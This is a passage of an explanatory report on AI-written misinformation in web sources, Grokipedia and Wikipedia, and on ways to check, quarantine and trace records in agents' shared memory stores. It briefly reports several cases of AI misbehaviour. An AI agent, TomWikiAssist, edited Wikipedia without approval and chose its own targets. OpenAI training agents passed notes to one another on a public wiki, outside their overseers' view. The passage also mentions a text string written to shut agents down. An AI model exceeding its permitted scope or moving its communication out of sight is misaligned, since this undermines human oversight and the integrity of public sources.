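The Northwestern figure for ChatGPT is probably a little low. The researchers divided the number of AI-written pages by the number of all pages ChatGPT cited, including those whose text they couldn't extract. If they extracted text from the same share of ChatGPT's pages as of the whole set, the corrected figure would be about 10%.

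That is still only a quarter of Graphite's estimate, and the choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Most of Graphite's questions asked for comparisons, and marketers have a strong incentive to answer those with cheap articles. In Graphite's data, the AI-written share was much lower for general questions. Graphite also counted pages that GPTZero labelled "Mixed", which may include articles that a person wrote and an AI system edited, while Allaham and Diakopoulos left out Pangram's most doubtful category.

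Both detectors make mistakes, mostly by missing AI-written text. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested them on 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 texts by recent models, and both detectors classified every text correctly. The detectors did worse on 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, where each missed about 30%. If all 105 were AI-written and Pangram misses the same proportion among cited pages, the true share in the Northwestern study would be about 23% instead of 16%. The test is less informative about false alarms, because the human texts date from before people used chatbots to polish their drafts.

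Most of the AI-written pages came from sites that the four systems rarely cited. The 25 most-cited sites supplied only 2.9% of the AI-written pages, so blocking a few large sites would barely reduce the total. The researchers looked through 200 pages that Pangram had classified as AI-written and found no notice disclosing that AI had written them.

Neither study checked whether the pages were accurate, so these figures don't show how often AI systems rely on false text. They also cover only answers that involve a search. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* that most of ChatGPT's answers to free users without an account involved no search. In the same data, government health sites, regulators and research sites had risen in ChatGPT's US citation rankings, while explainer sites had fallen. If that continues, the AI-written share could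 shrink even as AI-written pages become more common on the web.

### Grokipedia as a source for other systems

It is usually hard to tell who or what wrote a web page, but Grokipedia's authorship is known. xAI opened the encyclopedia in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles written by its Grok model, many based on Wikipedia's. *What did Elon change?*, a 2025 comparison of the two encyclopedias, found that much of Grokipedia's content closely follows Wikipedia, but that Grokipedia cites many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable.

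Grokipedia's articles can contain many errors. The journalist Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found two articles about himself. One merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002, and described him as manager of the Chicago White Sox in 1970. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, counted 32 errors in the other article, which was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". Grok seemed to have invented only seven of them. He found no errors in Wikipedia's much shorter article about him.

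Other companies' systems use Grokipedia as a source. In January 2026, the Guardian asked GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, and the model cited Grokipedia nine times. According to Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here*, the citations appeared on obscure topics, not on ones where Grokipedia was already known to mislead. The experiment with real capitals suggested that models are more likely to repeat an error on topics they know less well.

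Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* lists two of the topics on which the model did so: the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company, and the historian Richard Evans, an expert witness in a court case about Holocaust denial. The Guardian said it had previously debunked some of the details about Evans that ChatGPT repeated. This is the clearest reported case of one AI system repeating a falsehood while citing another system's article, but it doesn't show where the falsehood began.

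In a larger count around the time of the Guardian's tests, the search-data company Ahrefs found Grokipedia cited in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 2%, according to a Verge article quoted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. English Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million, or about 21%. The Verge also quoted an analyst who said that ChatGPT often listed Grokipedia among its first sources, while Google's AI Overviews tended to use it to supplement other sources.

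By March 2026, Ahrefs was counting 24.9 million citations of Wikipedia across several AI systems and 356,200 of Grokipedia, a ratio of 70 to one (Law, 2026, *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*). Wikipedia had about 1,600 times as many visits from search engines, so relative to those visits, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. AI systems may be a more important audience than people for a site like Grokipedia.

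It isn't clear whether AI systems cite Grokipedia more or less now than they did then. Stan Ventures' *The Rise and Fall of Grokipedia*, a marketing agency's analysis of Ahrefs data, reports that ChatGPT's citations fell from a peak of 26 a day to none by the end of February. A peak of 26 a day could not have produced the 263,000 responses in the earlier count, so the two figures must measure different things. Law's March count also listed ChatGPT as one of the two systems that cited Grokipedia most.

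None of these counts measures how many errors assistants passed on. An assistant may cite a Grokipedia article for a correct date, or list it beside other pages with the same information. But those pages may not be independent, since one may be the Wikipedia article that Grok adapted.

### When the only editor stops working

On a site that one model writes, corrections also depend on that model. Readers can suggest changes to Grokipedia, but Grok decides whether to accept them. *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (CJR, 2026) reports an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which found that by early 2026 Grok was proposing more than three-quarters of the changes itself. It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. Grok once suggested adding to Elon Musk's article that he had never been mentioned in the Epstein files, a day after the release of files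 that mentioned him several times.

The editing then stopped. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 34,519 articles that had at least one suggested change and found no decisions after late April. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. In June, the article on SpaceX still omitted the company's stock-market listing, even though several readers had suggested adding it. To check whether Grok was making changes that the public log didn't record, the researchers compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after the stoppage and found no changes to the text.

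Adair reports that updates resumed in late September. While they were stopped, any assistant that retrieved a Grokipedia article was reading text from April or earlier, with nothing in the article to indicate its age. The stoppage left old errors in place for five months but also prevented Grok from adding new ones.

### Wikipedia's ban on AI-written articles

AI systems cite Wikipedia often, so what happens there matters more. It was the most-cited site in the Northwestern study, and *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025), a list that Ahrefs updates, ranks it second, behind Reddit. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that AI had helped create about 5% of the English Wikipedia articles they sampled from August 2024.

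An agent can add text much faster than a person with a chatbot. In early March 2026, Wikipedia editors identified an account called TomWikiAssist as an AI agent that had written several articles and changed others. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026), its operator, Bryan Jacobs, is an executive at a financial technology firm who thought Wikipedia lacked some important information. He told the agent to edit, but it chose the articles and made the changes without asking him. Editors blocked the account for running an unapproved bot, not for writing anything false, and the agent maintained on its blog that its edits were accurate. The case shows that an agent could write to Wikipedia for weeks, but not that the agent contaminated the site.

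Agents have also used smaller public sites as shared stores. In mid-2026, agents that OpenAI was training left thousands of notes for one another on a public wiki, as Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

On 20 March 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles. The previous rule only prohibited using them to create articles from scratch. The new one has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review the changes and the model adds no content of its own, and they may use one to help translate articles from other language editions.

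The rule is simple but hard to enforce because editors see only the finished text. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an editor who said that a growing number of reports about language models was overwhelming editors. In *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Adair (2026) reports that Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the ban, pointed out that an agent can work all day and night. One editor tried and failed to stop TomWikiAssist with a string of text that was supposed to make any agent running on Claude shut down.

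Wikipedia editors look for signs of AI-generated text, such as invented references, and since September 2026 the English edition has warned people who paste in text that carries a chatbot's metadata. Someone who retypes the text or strips the metadata will not see the warning. A detector may also flag an article that a person wrote and a model polished, which the exception for copyediting allows. Editors can still remove a false statement without knowing who wrote it, and Wikipedia's public edit history shows when it was added.

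### Errors in small-language editions

The English ban does not apply to Wikipedia's other language editions, some of which have very few editors. Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review in September 2025 that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written almost all of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, often by pasting in machine translations. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles there were uncorrected machine translations.

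For a language with little other text online, Wikipedia can be a large part of the data available to train a translation model. A model trained on mistranslated articles may repeat their mistakes, and people may then use it to write more articles. This loop works mainly through retraining, but it also affects retrieval, since an assistant searching for a page in Greenlandic may find nothing better than the mistranslated articles.

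Small languages are at a disadvantage here because they have little correct text to dilute the errors and few readers who can notice them. An English speaker who tries to help by translating an article usually can't tell whether the result is wrong. The reports give good reason to think that this loop is running, but it is hard to prove that any particular translation mistake came from Wikipedia, since a model with too little training text makes many mistakes anyway.

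### Has anyone followed a falsehood all the way round?

No published case appears to trace a falsehood from an AI-written page, through another AI system's answer, to a new page that AI systems then retrieved. The Guardian's example of Richard Evans covers at most the first part of this path. In the cases of circular citation on Wikipedia, falsehoods completed the loop, but people did the copying.

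This doesn't mean that such loops are rare. Tracing one would take several kinds of data that seldom exist together:

- dated copies of the first page, and evidence that the claim did not appear anywhere earlier
- the text that the assistant retrieved and the answer it gave
- a record connecting that answer to the second page, such as the prompts and drafts of whoever published it
- a log showing that an assistant later retrieved the second page
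- repeated answers to the same question with and without each page in the search results, to check that the page made the difference

Outsiders can collect some of this. Web archives hold dated copies of many pages, and researchers can save an assistant's answers and citations, as Allaham and Diakopoulos did. But they can't easily control what ChatGPT retrieves. OpenAI's API would be more convenient for experiments, but its citations only partly match ChatGPT's. In one test, the two agreed more often on the site than on the exact page, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*. The exact page matters when researchers are tracing a single false claim.

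The connection between an answer and a later page is probably the hardest to establish. A detector may identify the second page as AI-written, but it can't show what the model had read. An identical error on both pages doesn't prove copying either, because different models often make the same mistake independently.

Public edit logs could help, but only if they are reliable. DiResta and Robertson found that Grokipedia's log had changed after the fact. Grok originally approved ten early changes to the article on the actress Prunella Scales. The log now shows nine of them as rejected, although their content seems to be in the article. Someone using that log to find out when a false claim was added could easily get the wrong answer.

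Strange errors would be the easiest to trace. Two models might independently get a date wrong by a year, but they are very unlikely to independently generate the claim that the founder of PolitiFact managed the White Sox. If that claim appeared in an assistant's answer and later in an unrelated biography, copying would be the obvious explanation. Halupedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that opened in 2026 and consists entirely of invented articles, contains many similarly distinctive claims. Researchers could search for them in assistants' answers and on other sites without planting new falsehoods.

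## Checking and quarantining records before agents can use them

The operator of a team or company store can require each record to pass a test, called an admission check, before it enters the store and other agents can retrieve it. Nobody can screen everything that enters the web this way. The value of an admission check depends mainly on whether it compares the record with its source text, other records, the judgement of other agents, or the world.

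These checks would give different results for the note about the 30-second timeout. The first agent's log gives the note some support, because one call failed after five seconds and the next succeeded with a limit of 30. The store's other records neither support nor contradict it, because it was the first on the subject. Another agent might well find it plausible. A few calls with a two-second limit would show that it was wrong.

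Some memory systems score a new record on whether it is relevant, novel and recent, but these scores can't replace a check for accuracy. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) points out that a false record can score just as well on all three. If a text gives 2012 as the year Alice graduated, a record that gives 2015 is equally relevant, novel and recent.

### Comparing a record with its source

Zhang and Li propose a check that works as follows:

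1. An agent reads some material, such as a document or the output of a tool, and extracts a possible fact.
2. A model rates how strongly the material supports the fact, from 0 (contradicted) through 0.5 (unclear) to 1 (fully supported).
3. The model gives five such ratings, and software averages them.
4. The fact enters the memory if the average is at least 0.7.

They tested this on three sets of facts, half of them false. MemContam has 1,000 true and 1,000 false facts drawn from variations on five short texts, including a recipe and a spacecraft's mission log. LoCoMo-Contam has 50 pairs of facts from ten very long conversations, and MSC-Contam has 41 pairs from 20 shorter ones. The two facts in each pair differ in one detail, such as whether Caroline moved from Sweden or from Germany.

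The table gives the results with one model, Qwen2.5-32B. F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the agent's later answers match the correct ones. The percentages of false facts admitted are derived from the paper's other figures.

| Test | True facts admitted | False facts admitted | False share of admitted facts | F1 with everything admitted | F1 with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemContam | 100% | 1% | 1.2% | 0.474 | 0.840 |
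| LoCoMo-Contam | 58% | 30% | 34.1% | 0.227 | 0.230 |
| MSC-Contam | 93% | 54% | 36.7% | 0.338 | 0.356 |

The check worked almost perfectly on short, clear texts but much less well on conversations. In the MSC test, it admitted more than half of the false facts. The F1 scores in that test hardly changed, but they are weak evidence of how well the check worked, because the researchers had put the true version of every fact directly into the memory, where the agent could find it regardless of what the check admitted.

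Many of the true facts that the check rejected had never been stated outright. For example, Caroline might mention Sweden in one conversation and her move in another, without ever saying in a single passage that she moved from Sweden. All four models tested had this problem, and admitted between 52% and 68% of the true facts in LoCoMo-Contam. Zhang and Li therefore recommend the check more for documents and tool outputs than for knowledge that emerges over a long conversation.

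The five ratings took about a third of a second per fact. A faster version asks for a single yes or no and uses the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers. It took less than 30 milliseconds and did at least as well on MemContam, but worse on LoCoMo-Contam.

A source check should be good at catching invented facts, which were a common starting point for errors in the failed runs described earlier. It could also catch a rule broader than the user's instruction, if the instruction is still available. But a faithful record of an out-of-date manual passes, because the check compares the record with the manual, not the product. Zhang and Li warn that people may treat a record as verified once it has passed.

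### Comparing a record with other records

Chen and colleagues tested a check that admitted only answers that agreed with most of the retrieved records. In stores that began with 90% false records, the check raised the false share to 99.3% for all five models. Without it, some of the same models ended with mostly true stores.

The agent retrieved eight of the ten records, and only one of the ten was true, so at least seven of the eight were always false. A model might still give the true answer, as Gemma sometimes did, but the check would reject it for disagreeing with the majority. Only false answers could enter the store, so it ended with about one true record in 150.

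The check counts records, so it favours whichever answer most of them already give. In stores that began with nine true records out of ten, it helped or made no difference for all five models.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a case in which the method from *ConsistencyGate* does harm, but the two checks use different references. In the MemContam test, the model compared each fact with the correct text it came from, whereas in Chen and colleagues' experiment the software compared each answer with records that were mostly wrong. Even an accurate comparison can admit a false answer when the records used for comparison are wrong.

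The conversation tests fall in between, because the model searched for support in the agent's memory, which held the conversation and the true facts that the researchers had added. The check might have admitted more falsehoods if they had added the false versions instead, but they didn't test this. The experiment with the majority check was also small, with three invented facts per starting mix, and Chen and colleagues do not extend its result to checks that combine agreement with other signals.

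Comparing records can still be useful if a disagreement leads to an investigation instead of a rejection. The first correction to a widespread error always conflicts with the majority of records, so a store that rejects records for conflicting with the majority will also reject that correction.

### Asking other agents to review a record

Zhu and colleagues use reviewers to keep an agent from storing its own mistakes as advice. In their method, Execute-Distill-Verify, two agents running different models each attempt a task twice without seeing each other's work. A third model compares the four logs and proposes lessons, including when each one applies. The two agents that attempted the task then read all the evidence and vote separately on every lesson. A lesson enters the memory only if both approve it.

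To see what the votes add, the researchers applied different rules to the same pool of proposed lessons, 80% of which human judges considered correct.

| Rule | Correct lessons kept | Incorrect lessons rejected | Share of kept lessons that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |
| First reviewer approves | 90% | 60% | 90.0% |
| Second reviewer approves | 88% | 68% | 91.7% |
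| Both approve | 82% | 88% | 96.5% |

The second reviewer helped about as much as an independent one would have. The first missed 40% of the incorrect lessons and the second missed 32%. If their misses had been unrelated, about 13% of the incorrect lessons would have been missed by both, and the actual figure was 12%. This is better than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistake. But the researchers don't report how many lessons were in the pool, so the close match could be luck.

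In simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, an agent completed 86.6% of tasks with the full method and 76.4% without a memory. The strongest alternative, in which one model compares four of its own attempts, reached 82.3%. The agents had built the memory from these same tasks, but the method still led on new tasks of the same kinds, by 85.1% to 81.1%.

The votes account for only part of this gain. On the shop tasks, the success rate was 82.2% without a memory, 87.1% with unreviewed lessons and 88.6% with reviewed ones. Adding a similar vote to the alternative method raised its score from 86.0% to 86.4%. Comparing attempts by different models seems to have mattered more than voting on the lessons afterward.

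On the same tasks, building the memory took 85% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than having one agent reflect on one attempt, but only about 14% more than the single-agent method with four attempts. The votes added about 6%. Agents later used 11% fewer tokens with the resulting memory than with the single-agent memory. The vote also discarded 18% of correct lessons, which may be a bigger drawback than the extra tokens.

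The reviewers read the existing logs but do not test the advice. They also did the task themselves, so a reviewer that misunderstood a rule while working may approve a lesson with the same misunderstanding. Zhu and colleagues froze the memory before testing it, so they did not measure how well the votes would work in a store that agents keep reading and rewriting.

### Replaying the decision behind a lesson

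An operator can also test how a lesson affects an agent's behaviour. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take an agent back to the decision that produced a lesson and compare its preferences with and without the lesson in its input. The rest of the input stays the same, and the agent doesn't carry out any action.

After each task, the agent picks up to five important decisions, writes a lesson from each and labels its original action as good or bad. The software then works out how far the lesson shifts the probabilities of the possible actions. If P is the set of probabilities without the lesson, Q the set with it, and A the average of the two, the shift is

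½ KL(P, A) + ½ KL(Q, A),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the Music Lab experiment, here with base-2 logarithms. The shift is 0 if the lesson changes nothing and 1 if P and Q have no actions in common.

To pass, a lesson from a good action needs a shift of at least 0.05, and one from a bad action needs at least 0.12. Suppose an agent is choosing between two actions. A lesson that raises the probability of a good action from 50% to 80% has a shift of 0.073, so it passes. A lesson that lowers the probability of a bad action from 50% to 20% has the same shift but fails. It would pass if it lowered the probability to 10%.

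A lesson must also shift the agent's choices in the right direction. A lesson from a good action has to make that action more likely and keep it as the agent's first choice. A lesson from a bad action has to make that action less likely or make a different one the first choice.

Most of the 2,785 lessons the researchers examined barely changed the agent's preferences, and some shifted them in the wrong direction. The next table shows how Qwen3.5-27B did on 402 new household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation.

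| Lessons in the memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| All | 73.4% |
| Those with a large enough shift | 74.9% |
| Those with a large enough shift in the right direction | 96.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement over storing everything came from checking the direction. The final memory also held 41% fewer lessons. The best competing memory system scored 92.5%, so the gain over other good methods was much smaller than the table might suggest. In a simulated online shop, the method used about a third fewer tokens than ReasoningBank, an earlier memory system, even counting the replays.

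The replay measures how a lesson influences the agent, but not whether the lesson is true. The agent labels its own actions, so if it mistakes a bad action for a good one, the check will favor a lesson that encourages the bad action. The timeout note could easily pass. The call succeeded after the agent raised the limit, so the agent would probably label that change as good. In a replay, the note would make the agent more likely to raise the limit again, and the check would count that in the note's favor.

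The method needs a list of possible actions and their probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. For those models, Yin and colleagues suggest comparing plans or repeated answers instead. In ALFWorld, they compared only the first token of each action, usually a verb, so the check couldn't distinguish putting a plate in the sink from putting it in the bin.

### Testing a record against the world

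None of these methods includes a new test of what a record claims. Such a test can catch an error that the source, the other records and the reviewers all share. In the earlier experiment with hospital records, for instance, the agent did better when it stored only solutions that matched known answers than when it stored solutions that a model had approved.

The right test depends on the claim. A program can call the billing service with a short limit, and an agent can open a file to see whether a version number is still there. Some claims are hard to test. An agent shouldn't delete a customer's data to confirm that deletion is permanent, and it may not be able to recreate a fault that happened once under heavy load.

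Checking a record against the world is usually slower and more expensive than asking a model, so an operator may have to ration these checks. The first record on a subject is a good one to check this way, because a grounded write helps most while few records exist. A majority check can't help at that point because there are no other records to compare.

### What a check costs when most records are true

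The tests in *ConsistencyGate* used equal numbers of true and false facts. A working store probably receives far more true records than false ones, which changes the effect of checking them.

Suppose agents write 1,000 records a day, of which 50 are false and 950 are true. A check rejects 80% of the false records and 10% of the true ones. It admits 10 false and 855 true records, so about 1.2% of the admitted records are false, compared with 5% of those written. But it rejects 95 true records, more than twice the number of false ones it rejects (40).

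The next table applies the error rates from the experiments to the same 1,000 records. The rates come from different kinds of records, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better.

| Error rates from | False records admitted | True records lost | False share of admitted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| The invented example | 10 | 95 | 1.2% |
| Source check, short texts | About 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
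| Source check, long conversations | 15 | 399 | 2.7% |
| Two reviewers | 6 | 171 | 0.8% |

In the invented example, the check loses about 2.4 true records for every false one it stops, so it is worthwhile if a false record does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a true record does good. That seems likely for a rule about payments and less likely for a tip about formatting. With the rates from long conversations, the harm would have to be more than 11 times the benefit.

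A check can also determine whether an error spreads. In the earlier analysis, a rare falsehood spread if k × g(1/k) was greater than 1. A check multiplies that value by the share of false records it admits, divided by the share of true records it admits. With the hypothetical check, the earlier example's value falls from 1.6 to 1.6 × 0.2/0.9, or about 0.36, so the falsehood's share of the store would shrink.

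The calculation assumes that the check has an 80% chance of catching each copy, independently of the others. Real checks are probably less reliable against copies, because a model that accepts a false claim once is likely to accept it again. A check might stop 80% of false claims but admit every copy of the other 20%.

### Holding records in quarantine

A store can quarantine records that fail a check instead of discarding them. Most agents then cannot retrieve those records until someone has looked at them more closely. In the invented example, 135 records a day would be quarantined, 95 of them true. At two minutes each, a person could review them in four and a half hours, while reviewing all 1,000 would take more than 33 hours. The ten false records that passed the check would still be in the store.

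Mozilla.ai's cq was designed to quarantine records more strictly, with every record starting with a small audience and having to qualify for a larger one. *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026) describes three levels: one agent's local store, an organisation's store and a public commons.

An example in the proposal happens to involve a timeout. Several agents at a financial company notice that an internal service needs 15 seconds during busy periods, not the five seconds in its documentation. Under the proposed design, their records would move through the levels like this:

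- **Local store.** Automatic filters look for personal data, hidden instructions and harmful content. The record then enters the agent's own store at once, and that agent can use it.
- **Organisation's store.** A person reads the record and approves, edits or rejects it. Other agents in the company can then find it and confirm or dispute it. In the example, 12 agents on four teams confirm the timeout.
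- **Public commons.** An agent removes the company's details and nominates the record. Another person reviews it, and may accept it, reject it or combine it with similar nominations from elsewhere. Agents anywhere can then use it.

Confirmations raise a record's confidence score. The design also counts how many organisations have contributed, since three confirmations from three organisations may be stronger evidence than 800 from two. If nobody confirms a record for 90 days, its score starts to fall.

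Keeping local stores private also makes agents less likely to copy one another's notes, so if several agents record the same timeout, they may have observed it independently. Confirmations in the organisation's store are weaker evidence because agents can read the record before confirming it.

In the last step of the example, an agent rewrites the record before publication to say that internal services may need three times their documented timeout during busy periods. The original observation was about one service at one company. The rewrite protects the company's privacy, but it also turns that observation into a general rule, and a reviewer outside the company can't easily tell how much evidence supports it.

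Wilson acknowledges that reviewers can judge whether a record looks correct, safe and generally useful, but cannot recreate the conditions in which the agent made its observation. Human review in cq is therefore closer to asking another agent's opinion than to testing whether the record is true, and a plausible error could pass both reviews.

Rejection also has limited effect. A record that fails review stays active at the level it came from, so an agent can keep using its own mistaken note. This protects organisations from losing records they rely on and still stops the error from reaching a wider audience.

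With decay, as with Copilot Memory's 28-day limit, a false record survives if agents keep confirming it. Decay can also penalise an accurate warning about a rare fault because nobody has needed the warning for three months.

Much of this was still a plan when Mozilla.ai launched its hosted service. According to *cq exchange*, users could keep records in a private area and accept or reject their agents' proposals in a browser, so the first human review was in use. Shared areas for organisations and a way for outsiders to nominate records for the public commons were still in development. Organisations could also run their own cq server instead of using the hosted service.

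Agents cannot publish directly on Stack Overflow for Agents, and a person must review and approve each contribution first, according to InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own*. Stack Overflow says that developers claim their agents by logging in, and that an agent's accuracy affects its owner's reputation on the site. Other agents can later report whether a fix worked for them.

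An unofficial copy of the launch text, *Stack Overflow for Agents*, describes the approval step as an instruction to the agent to show its draft to its owner before publishing. That would be weaker than a technical block, because the agent may not follow it. The owner may also be a poor judge of the draft, because someone who let an agent solve a problem unaided may know no more about the solution than what the agent wrote down.

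Neither *cq exchange* nor InfoQ gives figures for how many records people review, how long a review takes or how many they reject. A rejection rate near zero could mean either that the agents write excellent records or that people approve them without reading. Operators could help distinguish these cases by mixing in a few records they know to be false.

The speed of review also matters. If a solution waits a day for approval, other agents may spend that day solving the same problem again. If 135 records enter quarantine each day but reviewers check only 100, more than 1,000 will be waiting after a month. A backlog like that may overwhelm reviewers, as reports about AI-written text had overwhelmed Wikipedia's editors by the time of their ban, and reviewers may start to approve records after a glance.

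An operator could shorten the queue by matching each record's delay to its risk. A formatting tip might go straight into the store, while an instruction to skip a confirmation or change a payment would wait for a person to review it. The operator could also let agents see a waiting record if they are about to test it, which would save some repeated work and produce the evidence the reviewer needs.

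## Tracing where records came from and undoing the false ones

Every admission check lets some false records through, and agents may copy one many times before anyone notices. A record's provenance is the history of who wrote it and from what sources. Agents can use provenance to judge how far to trust a record, search software can use it to distinguish copies from independent evidence, and operators who find an error can use it to look for records that depend on that error.

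### What to write down

AAIF's overview of agent memory suggests that a record may need to carry its source, scope, writer and time of observation, whether anyone has verified it, and whether a later record has replaced it. The overview also recommends separating what somebody stated from what an agent inferred. The name of the model is worth adding, since agents that run on similar models tend to make the same mistakes. For the first note about the billing service, a full entry might look like this:

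| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Author | Coding agent working for the checkout team |
| Model | Name and version |
| Time | Call failed at 14:02, note written at 14:09 |
| Source records | None |
| External evidence | Log of two calls: one failed after five seconds, the next succeeded with a limit of 30 |
| Kind of claim | Inferred by the agent |
| Later edits | None |

A later agent could look up what the billing service was doing at 14:02, find the restart and reject the note within a minute, even though nothing in this entry shows that the note is false. Without the time and the log, the agent would have to check the note with no evidence to start from.

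In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a standard vocabulary for such histories. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a record or a log. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities. An agent, in PROV's broader sense, is any person, organisation or program that bears responsibility. Named relations connect these types. "wasGeneratedBy" links the note to the checkout task, "used" links the task to the call log, "wasDerivedFrom" links the note to the log, and "wasAttributedTo" links the note to the coding agent. Other relations cover revisions, quotations and primary sources, and one records when an entity stopped being valid. PROV has no relation to mark an inference as sound, so the link from the note to the log looks the same whether or not the agent read the log correctly.

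Software can reliably fill in when a record was written and who wrote it, but identifying its source records is harder. The store can log which records a search returned, but *MemShift* (2026), a study of personal memories that models derive from a user's data, found that a log of what an agent read only approximates what its conclusions depend on. An agent that receives eight records may use only one. If the software links each new record to all eight that the agent received, a record can have up to 584 ancestors within three steps, most of them irrelevant. The log also omits whatever the agent knew from training. Asking the agent to name the records it relied on gives a shorter list, but the agent can get that list wrong.

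### Labels for the agent that reads the record

The simplest way to use provenance is to show it to the agent reading the record. In the conference talk *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, Argha describes a test at the software company Arcade.dev. The company's system put a warning before stored text, telling the agent that another agent had written the text and that it might be out of date. One kind of contamination fell from 88.8% to 33.3%.

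The talk's published summary doesn't name the models, give the number of trials or explain which kind of contamination it means. The two percentages match eight and three cases out of nine with the decimals cut off, so the test may have been tiny, although larger tests could produce the same figures. The summary also doesn't report how the warning affected the agents' use of correct records. In the web-browsing experiment described earlier, a similar warning reduced the harm from wrong notes but also some of the benefit of correct ones. An AAIF article about the conference calls the result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary", which seems fair because more than a third of the contamination remained.

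A warning about the whole store can't help an agent choose between two records that disagree. Chen and colleagues tested labels that gave each record's origin, using the same invented facts as in their other experiments. They predicted that the labels would reduce contamination in at least four of five models when the store began 90% false. The labels did so in two models, or three when the results were compared with a larger set of unlabelled runs. The rate of copying falsehoods fell from 80% to 22% in one model but rose from 31% to 58% in another.

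The likely reason is that an agent's own records in these stores were right about as often as the records it had read, so knowing that an agent wrote something gave the reader no reason to doubt it.

Chen and colleagues then varied how well the labels matched the truth. In all five models, contamination was lowest with accurate labels, higher with scrambled ones, and highest with reversed ones. But when they added two intermediate levels, every model did worse with scrambled labels than with labels that were wrong somewhat more often than right. They therefore withdrew the claim that a label's effect depends only on its correlation with truth.

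Scrambled labels were also harmful. They used the same words as the accurate labels but carried no information, and contamination ended at 86%, well above 66%, the midpoint between the results for accurate and reversed labels. The researchers suggest that such labels require a judgement about each record but provide no basis for it. These runs covered only three topics for each model, so the figures for individual models are rough.

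An operator can check a sample of records to see whether a proposed label separates true records from false ones. If 5% of the records labelled "written by an agent" are false, and so are 5% of the others, the label is probably not worth showing. The label "tested with a two-second limit" should separate them better, because a record that has passed a real test is more likely to be true.

Argha also recommends tying a record to the files it describes. The software stores a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever a file does, and warns the reader if the file no longer matches. This would catch a note about a version number that somebody has since updated, but not the timeout note, because the billing service's code never changed.

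### Counting observations instead of records

Provenance can also correct the double counting that makes copied claims look confirmed. Suppose a search on the billing service returns five records:

- Record 1 is the original note, which rests on the failed call.
- Record 2, about the refund program, rests on record 1.
- Record 3, the guide for new developers, rests on records 1 and 2.
- Record 4, the reviewer's rule, rests on records 1, 2 and 3.
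- Record 5 comes from an agent that timed a series of ordinary calls and got every reply in under a second.

Software can follow the links back from each record until it reaches an observation made outside the store, then count the distinct observations. Records 1 to 4 lead to the failed call and record 5 leads to the timed calls, so the five records amount to two pieces of evidence, one on each side.

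If an agent treats every record as a separate test that is right 70% of the time, four records against one give odds of (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1 (93% confidence), in favour of the 30-second timeout. If it counts observations instead, the odds are even, which is a good reason to run a test. An agent that looked at what was observed would do better, since a series of normal replies is much stronger evidence than one failure.

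The same correction matters in stores that attach probabilities to claims. Chen and colleagues discuss a 2026 design by Liao and others that keeps competing conclusions side by side, removes none of them, and updates their probabilities with a rule called Noisy-OR. In its usual form, the rule gives the chance that at least one of several independent supports is sound:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

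One support with a probability of 70% makes a claim 70% likely, and four such supports make it 99% likely. If the store counted each copy of the timeout note as a new observation, the error would look almost certainly true. Chen and colleagues leave open whether accumulating false records would have this effect in Liao's design.

A missing link does similar damage, because a copy that doesn't name its source looks like a new observation. An operator could choose not to count records that have neither external evidence nor listed sources. This rule is cautious, but it also excludes genuine observations by agents that kept poor notes. Even correctly linked records may not be independent, since several failed calls may all result from the same restart.

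### Withdrawing a conclusion when its reasons fail

In 1979, long before AI agents had shared memories, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that can retract a belief and its consequences. It stores each belief with its justifications, each of which is a set of other beliefs that together support it. A justification holds only while every belief in it holds, and a belief holds as long as at least one of its justifications holds. When a belief no longer holds, the program rechecks every belief whose justifications include it.

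The table applies this to invented records from the shop. An operator has learned of the restart and withdrawn the failed call as evidence of how the service normally behaves.

| Record | Justifications | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A. The billing service needs a 30-second timeout | The failed call | Withdrawn |
| B. The refund program should wait 30 seconds | A | Withdrawn |
| C. The checkout page should show a "please wait" message | A, or else a user test in which customers pressed "Pay" twice | Stands |
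| D. The message should count down from 30 seconds | A and C together | Withdrawn |

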